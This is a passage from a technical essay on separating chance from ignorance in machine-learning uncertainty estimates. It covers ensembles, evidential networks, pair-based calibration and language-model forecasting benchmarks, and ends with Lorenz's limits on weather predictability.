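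Pretraining made the split worse here too. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were very small and both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. This matters because developers often start from a pretrained network.

The label-noise check is harder to interpret when a model learns from a few examples in its input. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) corrupted some of those examples and found that the epistemic estimate rose along with the aleatoric one. The size of the epistemic rise depended on the Bayesian approximation. Part of that rise may be justified, since a few noisy examples leave more doubt about the rule than a few clean ones.

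An easier check needs no change to the data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that retraining a model from different random starting weights should leave the aleatoric estimate the same, apart from numerical error. If the estimate changes by more than that, it is unreliable, but even a stable estimate may be consistently wrong.

### The disentanglement benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the largest comparison of these methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, testing 19 methods on 13 tasks using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained network, trained each method for 50 passes through the data, and repeated the best settings with five random seeds.

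Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split. For each one, Mucsányi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric parts across images, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. An image with a high epistemic number almost always had a high aleatoric number too, so the two numbers gave little more information than their total.

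Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. De Jong and colleagues argue that correlation can't show that a split has failed, because correct estimates must be correlated if the true uncertainties are. Toure and Stephens attribute much of the result to the pretrained network.

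These objections weaken the benchmark's conclusion but don't overturn it. The correlations are far above 0.45, though that figure relies on a model's epistemic estimates. Pretraining also cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results if, as de Jong and colleagues report, the benchmark trained that network from scratch. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. An estimator's averages across a dataset can respond correctly to more noise or more data while its two estimates for individual images remain hard to tell apart. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks establish little about individual cases, which a system has to judge when choosing its next step.

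Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the estimates with human judgement. Several people had labelled each ImageNet test image, and the researchers treated the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. For almost every method, the rank correlation between the estimates and this entropy was between 0.37 and 0.46. Even a perfect method would score below 1 because many images tie, but the researchers see plenty of room for improvement. Human disagreement is an imperfect standard because it can reflect people's ignorance as well as noise in the image. For example, people may disagree about a dog's breed because the photograph is blurred or because they don't know the breeds.

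The Mahalanobis score had almost no correlation with human disagreement, as an epistemic score should. It was also the best method for distinguishing corrupted images from clean ones. Its correlation with the aleatoric score, taken from an ordinary network's output, was only 0.15. But the researchers had tuned the Mahalanobis score on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level.

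### Why ensembles fail in both directions

The disagreement among an ensemble's members depends on how researchers train them, and it may not match their epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the disagreement can be far smaller or far larger than that uncertainty.

Young's Theorem 5 covers the case where disagreement between models vanishes. For example, eight networks could learn to predict button B for many devices like the one whose button B is wrong one time in ten, seeing only a log of button A presses for each device. The best forecast is still 50%, and as training improves, every network approaches it and their disagreement goes to zero. The entropy formula then gives one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, but the correct figures are 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic.

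The theorem holds for an ensemble of any size, provided there is a single best forecast and training reliably finds it. In Young's experiment with eight small networks, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. An ensemble that represented the ignorance correctly would have half its members forecasting red at 10% and half at 90%, but successful training removes that spread.

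Theorem 6 covers the opposite case, in which many sets of weights fit the data equally well. For example, a model might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight and add the results, with training data in which the second input is always zero. Training sets the first weight but leaves the second at its random starting value. On a new case where the second input is not zero, the ensemble's members disagree by an amount that depends on how widely the researchers scattered the starting weights.

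For linear models with more weights than training examples, Young gives the exact result:

ensemble variance = α² × d

true epistemic variance = τ² × d

α is the spread of the starting weights, τ is the spread of the true weights considered plausible before seeing the data, and d measures how much of the new input lies in directions the data didn't constrain. Doubling α quadruples the disagreement among the models, even though nobody has gained or lost any knowledge. When Young trained ensembles of 256 models, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

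Because d appears in both expressions, such an ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by how little the data constrain them, and only the scale is arbitrary. Real ensembles fall between the cases the two theorems describe, because researchers stop training early and tune the starting weights for other reasons. A shared starting point may also explain why the fine-tuned copies in de Jong and colleagues' experiment disagreed so little.

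Even the ranking can become unreliable in larger networks, especially on unfamiliar inputs. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five models that predict how an environment will change after an action. The models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their actual errors in situations like those produced by purposeful behaviour, but 0.027, no better than chance, in situations produced by random actions. Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed photographs of house numbers into the test images. The networks' estimates of epistemic uncertainty were not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the ordinary images, although the training data contained nothing like the house numbers.

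Noise can also raise disagreement indirectly. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combines several programs that outline a structure in brain scans. A poor scan is noisier, but it also differs from the scans the programs were trained on, and each program may respond to that difference in its own way. The paper concludes that the programs' disagreement can't easily be assigned to either kind of uncertainty.

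### What training rewards

Evidential networks avoid the extra computation an ensemble needs, but the usual training method doesn't reward them for representing their epistemic uncertainty accurately. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves this for the simple case of a coin.

The usual method penalises a predicted spread of probabilities by averaging the penalties of the probabilities within it. Suppose the coin is fair and the penalty is the Brier score. A network that puts all its weight on 50% has an average penalty of 0.25 per toss. One that divides its weight equally between 30% and 70% has an average penalty of 0.29, even though its overall forecast is also 50%. The network can always lower its penalty by removing the spread. After seven heads in ten tosses, the output with the lowest penalty is complete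 certainty that the chance of heads is 70%, and after a single toss that lands heads, it is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

Designers therefore add a reward for spread and choose how much weight to give it. Bengs and colleagues prove that too small a weight still produces false certainty, while too large a weight leaves spread even after unlimited data. They then simulated a fair coin and measured the width of the best output in bits, from 0 for complete certainty to almost 10 for complete ignorance of the bias:

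| Weight on spread | After 10 tosses | After 1,000 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The designer's choice of weight affects the width as much as the number of tosses does. A weight of 10 after 100,000 tosses gives the same width as a weight of 0.1 after 1,000. The width also doesn't reflect how informative the tosses are. With a weight of 0.5 and 1,000 tosses, it was about 6 bits both for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating from a uniform prior would also give about 6 bits for the fair coin, but only 4.8 for the biased one, whose chance of heads is easier to estimate.

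Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to missing information. A single outcome is evidence about a probability but not about how sure the network should be of that probability, so later work turned to several outcomes for the same input. Bengs and colleagues' proofs leave open a narrow range of weights that might work, though they expect tighter proofs to shrink it. The proofs also don't cover ensembles or Bayesian updating, where a prior supplies the initial spread.

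Later studies of evidential networks reached similar conclusions. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that the networks' epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concluded that this uncertainty is meaningful only in relative terms. A relative measure can be enough for some purposes. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, uses evidential learning as a rough guide and acknowledges that it is not an exact measurement.

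### Improvements since the benchmark

JUCAL, a method by Heiss and colleagues, corrects the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty separately after training. The standard correction, temperature scaling, usually applies a single constant to make the averaged forecast more or less confident. This cannot help an ensemble that overestimates noise near its training data and underestimates the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge further away.

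JUCAL uses two constants. The first, c₁, adjusts each model's confidence by raising its odds to the power 1/c₁, so c₁ = 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. The second, c₂, widens or narrows the differences between models. If two models give odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, their average on a logarithmic scale is 3 to 1. Setting c₂ = 2 doubles each model's distance from that average, so their odds become 27 to 1 and 1 to 3. This lowers the combined forecast from 70% to 61%. If both models give 3 to 1, c₂ doesn't change their odds. JUCAL tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the lowest logarithmic penalty on held-out data.

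On six text-classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set, JUCAL lowered the logarithmic penalty by up to 15% compared with the best existing corrections. On most of them, an ensemble of five models corrected with JUCAL did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of fifty. JUCAL also did well on the data-size check. When the training data grew from 10% to 100% of the full set, the fifty-model ensembles' epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six tasks, while their aleatoric estimate usually did not fall consistently.

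But the logarithmic penalty scores only the combined forecast, so JUCAL improves the split only where a better split gives a better forecast on the held-out data, which may contain few unfamiliar inputs. JUCAL also cannot repair the collapse in Young's Theorem 5, because multiplying a disagreement of zero by any constant still gives zero.

Other researchers estimate each part with a different method, as Mucsányi and colleagues recommended. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) does this for tracking objects in video, and its two estimates had a correlation of only 0.048. A low correlation doesn't show that either estimate is accurate, but there is some evidence that these measure what they should. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.48 with the remaining error, and the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the models grew.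 However, using separate methods doesn't guarantee that the estimates will be unrelated. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two parts still reached 0.91 for one Bayesian model.

Direct training on the aleatoric part looks more promising where suitable labels exist. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a text model a separate aleatoric output with its own training signal. That output's correlation with the target stayed near 0.78 regardless of ensemble size. When the researchers removed the output, the correlation collapsed, and disagreement within the ensemble could not substitute for the missing output.

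Toure and Stephens improved the epistemic part of the uncertainty estimate by dividing mutual information among the possible classes. In grading diabetic eye disease, they referred the cases with the most epistemic uncertainty about the severe grades to a specialist. This reduced their overall measure of missed severe disease by 35% compared with referral by total mutual information. With dropout sampling, the same score gave almost no improvement, so the result depends heavily on the Bayesian approximation.

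### Choosing an estimator

Many tasks don't require splitting uncertainty into two parts. When Mucsányi and colleagues used uncertainty to predict which answers were wrong, most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network's output. Evidential networks did better on this task but were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared at equal accuracy. Two methods that used held-out data, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation (which fits a bell curve around the trained weights), were among the best at giving accurate probabilities.

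| Job | Reasonable first choice | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rank answers by risk of error | Ordinary output probabilities | AUROC close to 0.5 |
| State accurate probabilities | Temperature scaling or Laplace approximation | Events given 70% happen much more or less often |
| Flag unfamiliar inputs | Distance score, tested on several kinds of change | Familiar and unfamiliar inputs get similar scores |
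| Estimate noise for one input | Separate output trained on repeated labels or measurements | Estimate shifts when only the amount of data changes |
| Judge whether more of the same data would help | Ensemble trained from scratch | Disentanglement ratio above 0.3 when labels get noisier |

Any method needs to be tested on the kind of data the system will be used on. On nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

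An epistemic number close to zero is the hardest result to interpret, because it may mean either that the model has learned all it can or that its members have converged on the same hedged answer. To find out which, a tester can include cases whose answers depend on a fact missing from the training data, such as the position of the switch behind button B. If the epistemic number stays near zero on those cases too, it is not measuring ignorance.

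## What calibration can and cannot show

Anyone can check a stated probability against what later happens, without access to the model. This makes calibration the easiest aspect of a model's uncertainty to test, and often the only one when a developer keeps the model's internals secret. But even perfect calibration doesn't show that a model can distinguish chance from ignorance.

### Measuring calibration

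To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events an 80% chance and 60 of them happen, then gives another 100 events a 30% chance and 20 happen. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

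The Brier score for these 200 forecasts is 0.225. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a formula from Murphy (1973) that splits such a score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Squared gap between forecasts and frequencies | ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.1² | 0.025 |
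| Resolution | How far each group's frequency is from the overall rate of 40% | ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.2² | 0.040 |
| Outcome variance | Error of someone who knows only the overall rate | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.240 |

A forecaster who gave all 200 events a 40% chance would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.24, because those forecasts have no resolution. ECE is also unreliable in small samples. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 300 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would typically have an ECE of about 0.06, because the outcomes of the 30 events in each bin rarely match the forecast rate exactly.

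No forecaster can change the outcome variance, but a better-informed one can offset more of it with resolution. If the forecaster in the example lowered the 80% forecasts to 60% and the 30% forecasts to 20%, the miscalibration would disappear and the score would fall to 0.20. It is tempting to take what remains for the noise floor, but it has two components:

score after recalibration = noise floor + variance of the true chances among events with the same forecast

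Researchers call the last term the grouping loss because it arises when a forecaster gives the same forecast to events with different probabilities. Forecasts of 50% score 0.25 both for fair coins and for coins that each favour an unknown side 99 to 1. For the fair coins, the whole score is noise, while for the biased coins, 0.01 is noise and 0.24 is grouping loss.

Calibration is still useful. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) describes it as information about how many events will occur but not which ones. He proves that this can be enough to predict the total payoff of a series of decisions, provided the forecasts are calibrated separately on each set of events with the same stakes. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can use such forecasts, but someone deciding whether to investigate one particular case needs more information than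 calibration provides.

### Tossing each coin twice

Suppose a tester has a record of a thousand tosses, each from a different coin. The record is a random sequence of heads and tails at even odds if the coins are fair, and also if each coin is strongly biased towards a side chosen at random. Because the distribution is the same in both cases, no score calculated from the record can show whether a forecast of 50% reflected chance or ignorance, however many coins are tossed.

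A fair coin and a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.01 differ in their chance of landing heads twice in a row. For the fair coin, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the other, it is the average of 0.99² and 0.01², or about 0.49.

| Two tosses of the same coin | Fair coin | Coin favouring an unknown side 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.01 |
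| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Tossing ten coins twice each is usually enough to tell whether they are fair or biased. The chance that both tosses match for all ten is 1 in 1,024 if the coins are fair and 82% if they are biased. The pairs of tosses also measure both components of the Brier score. The grouping loss is the share of double heads minus the share expected from independent tosses, 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. The noise floor is, as before, half the share of mismatched pairs, here 0.01.

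### Training a model on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. Each training example contains an input and two independent responses to it, such as labels from two people. The model predicts one response, then predicts the other after seeing the first. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing by looking. A model that doesn't know which way a coin is biased moves from 50% to 98% after seeing one toss, and the size of this change measures its ignorance:

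epistemic variance = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

For the biased coin this is 0.5 × (0.98 − 0.5) = 0.24, and for the fair coin it is zero. After training, the model can take one of its own guesses as the first response and calculate how much seeing it would change the prediction, so it doesn't need a second response from the world.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs gives the correct average and variance of the true probabilities among inputs it cannot distinguish. The result holds for any data-generating process. It also limits how often individual forecasts can be far off. If the model forecasts 50% with an epistemic variance of 0.0005, the true chance is between 40% and 60% in at least 95% of such cases. The guarantee depends on calibration on pairs, which training encourages but cannot ensure.

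The researchers tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so they knew fairly precisely what share of people chose each label. The best pair-trained model estimated its squared error at 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks had almost the same actual error, 0.053, but the estimate based on disagreement among the networks was only 0.014. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each image and adding classes. The ensemble's error rose to 0.148, while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained model's error rose to 0.150, and its estimate rose to 0.153.

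In another experiment, a small language model learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with randomly chosen true statements about the digit. An answer could have a low probability because the model hadn't learned the digit or because many true statements were possible. The ratio of the answer's initial probability to its probability after the model is shown that same answer separates these cases. For a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the rate of statements that the true process would never produce. The rate of false statements usually stayed within this limit. But the ratio occasionally exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached 10,000 or more for a few malformed answers.

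The method also worked in a simulated task where experts crossed a frozen lake and always avoided an unsafe patch. The model imitated them but could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was out of view, filters based on the ratio rejected routes that might cross it and kept safe ones.

All of this requires two real outcomes for each training input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair prediction to continuous quantities, proves that a model trained on one outcome per input can estimate only its total uncertainty.

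### Higher-order calibration

Two outcomes per input reveal the average and variance of the true chances, but not their full distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises the approach to any number of outcomes per input. In its example, a model looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Either every scan with that forecast is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's verdict per scan cannot show which is true, but a second independent opinion can, because doctors would disagree about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

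A higher-order predictor outputs a spread over possible probabilities, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%". It has higher-order calibration if the true probabilities of all the inputs that receive a given output match that output's spread. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the entropy formula's aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those inputs. As with pairs, the result holds for any data-generating process. Ensembles can also be tested for higher-order calibration, whatever method produced their spread.

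For yes-or-no questions, a predictor calibrated on k outcomes per input is provably within 1/√k of full higher-order calibration, so 100 outcomes bring it within 0.1. Two outcomes per input are enough if uncertainty is measured by variance, but entropy can require more. For example, imagine two boxes of coins. In the first, half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. In the second, 64% of the coins are fair, 18% always land heads and 18% always land tails. Two tosses of the same coin give double heads 34% of the time in both boxes, but the aleatoric entropy is 0.72 bits for the first box and 0.64 bits for the second. It takes four tosses per coin to tell the boxes apart.

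Under the paper's bound, the test also needs about 1,000 scans at each forecast level, each with two opinions, to estimate the distribution of paired verdicts to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The guarantee applies to the average over a group of scans, so the estimate for any one scan may be wrong. Doctors trained from the same textbook may also share mistakes, and their agreement would then make a scan look clearer than it is.

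A weaker standard doesn't require repeats. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a predictor "epistemically calibrated" if, across all the cases where it gives a particular spread, events happen at that spread's average rate. A predictor fails if its 50% forecasts are accurate overall but too high when the spread is wide and too low when it is narrow. However, the standard doesn't test whether the spread is the right width. A predictor that gave a wide spread for fair coins and a narrow one for coins of unknown bias would pass, since heads would come up half the time in each group.

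### How well language models forecast real events

An election, earnings report or interest-rate decision can't be repeated to collect a second outcome, so tests of forecasting measure only ordinary calibration and accuracy. Many of these tests take their questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

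In one of the newest tests, FABench, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions from the standpoint of 1 July 2026, after all the models' pretraining data ended. Each model answered once without tools and once with a search tool that returned only material published before that date. The paper reports scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which convert to these Brier scores (a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25):

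| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Search improved every model, so some of each model's uncertainty was a gap that public information could close. Leaked outcomes are an unlikely explanation, because an archive of pages captured before 1 July alone gave about four fifths of the gain. The models that read the most pages also gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained much less than the other leading models.

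The remaining error is harder to classify. On 76 questions the models' average score was worse than 0.25 both with and without search. Some of these failures may be bad luck, but the research logs also contain avoidable mistakes. For example, models trusted a specific rumour over a newer official statement, or applied the production schedule of one commemorative coin to another. In other cases the public record was misleading. Every prominent forecast overestimated one film's opening, and the models treated the few forecasts that differed as remote possibilities.

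On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored close to the market when they could search, and three scored slightly above it. Without search, all eight did worse than the market. The sample is small, but the result is better than earlier ones. In older results from ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best models between 0.122 and 0.136, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). Those scores are lower than FABench's because the questions were different, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within each test.

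Li and colleagues tested older models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without search. On the roughly 1,500 that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 for a constant forecast at the overall rate of "yes". Qwen2.5-32B was indistinguishable from the constant forecast, and Qwen2.5-7B was worse. The Claude models' small advantage may be overstated, because the paper lists training cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four, so they may have seen some outcomes. In their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that recalls an outcome can appear to have predicted it.

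### What overconfidence implies

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. All five were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified:

| Model | Average confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
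| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 80.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% |

The paper also reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, the worst of the five, and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. That figure probably reflects a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it almost certainly reported confidence in its own answer. The scoring would then have treated "95% sure of no" as a 95% chance of yes. The averages in the table are more reliable because they are nearly the same under either interpretation of the probabilities.

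A forecaster who gives a probability too close to 0 or 1 claims to have resolved more uncertainty than they have. For a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, a forecast of 80% implies that 0.72 of the original bit of uncertainty remains. If such forecasts are right only 65% of the time, 0.93 bits remain. The forecaster has claimed to resolve 0.28 bits but has resolved only 0.07.

Overconfidence is a different mistake from confusing chance with ignorance. A model might give a 95% forecast for something close to a coin toss, or for a question that ten minutes of reading would have settled the other way. Both forecasts are overconfident, and the calibration error doesn't show which kind the model made.

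Overconfidence may also be less of a problem in the newest models. On FABench, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 with search, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get by chance on so few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate, but its ECE was 0.110, which is unlikely to be due to chance. ECE doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too bold from those that are too cautious, so Claude's score could reflect either or both.

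### Why models might overstate their confidence

One likely cause is training that rewards definite answers. If a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, its score is the same whether it states a confidence of 55% or 99%. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that such rewards can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves. Nel suggests that human raters may add to the problem by preferring answers that sound confident.

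Another possibility is that a stated probability doesn't express a single stable belief. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances of related stock market events and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. In one case, the stated chances of two non-overlapping ranges of returns were 40% and 38.33%, but for the combined range it was 81.67%. The gambler could buy bets on the separate ranges, sell one on the combined range and profit whatever happened.

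The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase such contradictions tenfold. Models with more consistent probabilities also tended to forecast more accurately, so consistency is a useful check before outcomes are known. But consistency alone proves little, because a forecaster who is always certain of the same absurd outcome is perfectly consistent.

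A model can also be overconfident because it uses evidence poorly, for example by relying on a fact about the wrong event. Rewarding calibration would probably make such a model more cautious on average without teaching it to recognise the mistake. These explanations are compatible, and existing tests don't show how much each contributes to overconfidence.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning may also make a model more confident without new evidence. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from a factual question. As gpt-oss-20b reasoned, its wording moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", but the answer was still wrong.

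*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Suppose a model commits to a guess at the start. Each later step depends on that guess and tends to support it. If the model's confidence reflects how consistent its reasoning is, its confidence grows, but its chance of being right stays the same because the guess never changes. The argument applies only when a model keeps its first guess, and models sometimes change theirs.

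Measurements suggest that longer reasoning does not in itself cause overconfidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning made models that process images and text more confident on average, even when they were wrong, but that longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence. Mentioning an answer repeatedly during the reasoning raised its probability. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between length and confidence. On tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning brought lower and better-calibrated confidence.

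Evidence about forecasting specifically is limited. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer before reasoning. Its answer was usually the same as after full reasoning and its confidence was nearly the same, so reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. Reasoning seems to matter more when a model must also decide what to look up. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026 and found that a search-based forecaster did markedly worse at low reasoning effort than at higher settings.

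A system can be justified in becoming more confident without more data if the obstacle was computation, as with rule 30. Confidence that rises while accuracy stays the same is the warning sign. When a future event depends largely on chance, a system can organise the evidence by calculation, but it cannot calculate what will happen.

### Correcting the forecasts

The simplest correction adjusts a model's probabilities after the model produces them. Platt scaling fits a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, then applies it to new forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a version of this method with an agent that searches for evidence.

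Developers can also change the reward during training. Sarfati and colleagues describe a method by Damani and colleagues (2026) that adds a Brier penalty to the reward for a right answer. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it states 100%, the expected reward falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A related method by Ma and colleagues (2026) trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, because improving one can interfere with the other.

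Neither kind of correction shows how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this with a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a spread of possible probabilities. They show that training on single outcomes cannot determine how wide the spread should be, because narrow and wide spreads around 60% receive the same penalty. Bengs and colleagues identified the same gap in the data for evidential networks.

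Dai and colleagues fill the gap with human forecasts. They train the spread to match the range of probabilities that different people gave on the forecasting site Metaculus, or the movement of the price over time on Polymarket. On 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, the method generally gave more accurate and better-calibrated forecasts than the alternatives, and its spread predicted errors better than stated confidence did.

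The spread is therefore useful, but it measures human disagreement rather than ignorance. If a hundred people had to forecast the first toss of a coin with a strong but unknown bias, all of them should say 50%. A model trained to match their answers would learn to report almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

A language model can also improve a forecast that is better than its own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined four open models with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best language model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecasts after calibration, but the combination's score was 3.35% better than theirs.

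This works if the model's disagreement with the outside forecast helps predict that forecast's errors. Write g for the outside forecast, f for the model's forecast and y for the outcome. The combination g + λ(f − g) has the lowest expected Brier score when

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

If the outside forecast tends to be too high when the model's is lower, and too low when the model's is higher, λ is positive and the combined forecast should move towards the model's. If the differences between the two forecasts are unrelated to the outside forecast's errors, λ is zero and the model adds nothing. Showing the models the outside forecast first roughly halved their potential contribution, probably because their answers moved towards it.

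The corrections were larger for markets and crowds with few participants. No forecaster can reliably reduce error that is pure noise, so the improvement also implies that about 3% of the outside forecasts' remaining error was reducible.

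## How far ahead weather can be predicted

Weather, like an election, can't be rerun, but the atmosphere follows known physical laws. Meteorologists have used those laws for sixty years to estimate how far ahead weather can be forecast, and their estimates provide an outside standard for judging a learned model. If a model makes large errors five days ahead, better data or a better model could probably reduce them. A confident forecast for a particular day five weeks ahead would need exceptional evidence.

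### Two kinds of error growth

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a system of three equations in which two almost identical starting states eventually lead to very different results. On average, small errors in this system double at a steady rate until they reach a maximum, where the forecast is no better than a state picked at random. The range of a forecast is then roughly

range = doubling time × log₂(maximum error / initial error)

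If errors double every two days, an initial error of one sixteenth of the maximum reaches the maximum in eight days, and an error half that size takes ten. Each further halving adds two days. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) points out that a forecaster could predict this system as far ahead as they liked by measuring the starting state accurately enough.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, described the possibility that weather can be predicted only up to a finite limit, which no improvement short of perfection can exceed. He estimated that errors in the position and strength of a storm double roughly every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small turbulent eddies around them faster still. These small errors then spread to larger motions. Measuring finer detail confines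 the initial errors to smaller eddies, where they grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the gains shrink fast enough, their total is finite. Lorenz called such systems "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Palmer calls this finite limit the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the milder sensitivity of the 1963 equations.

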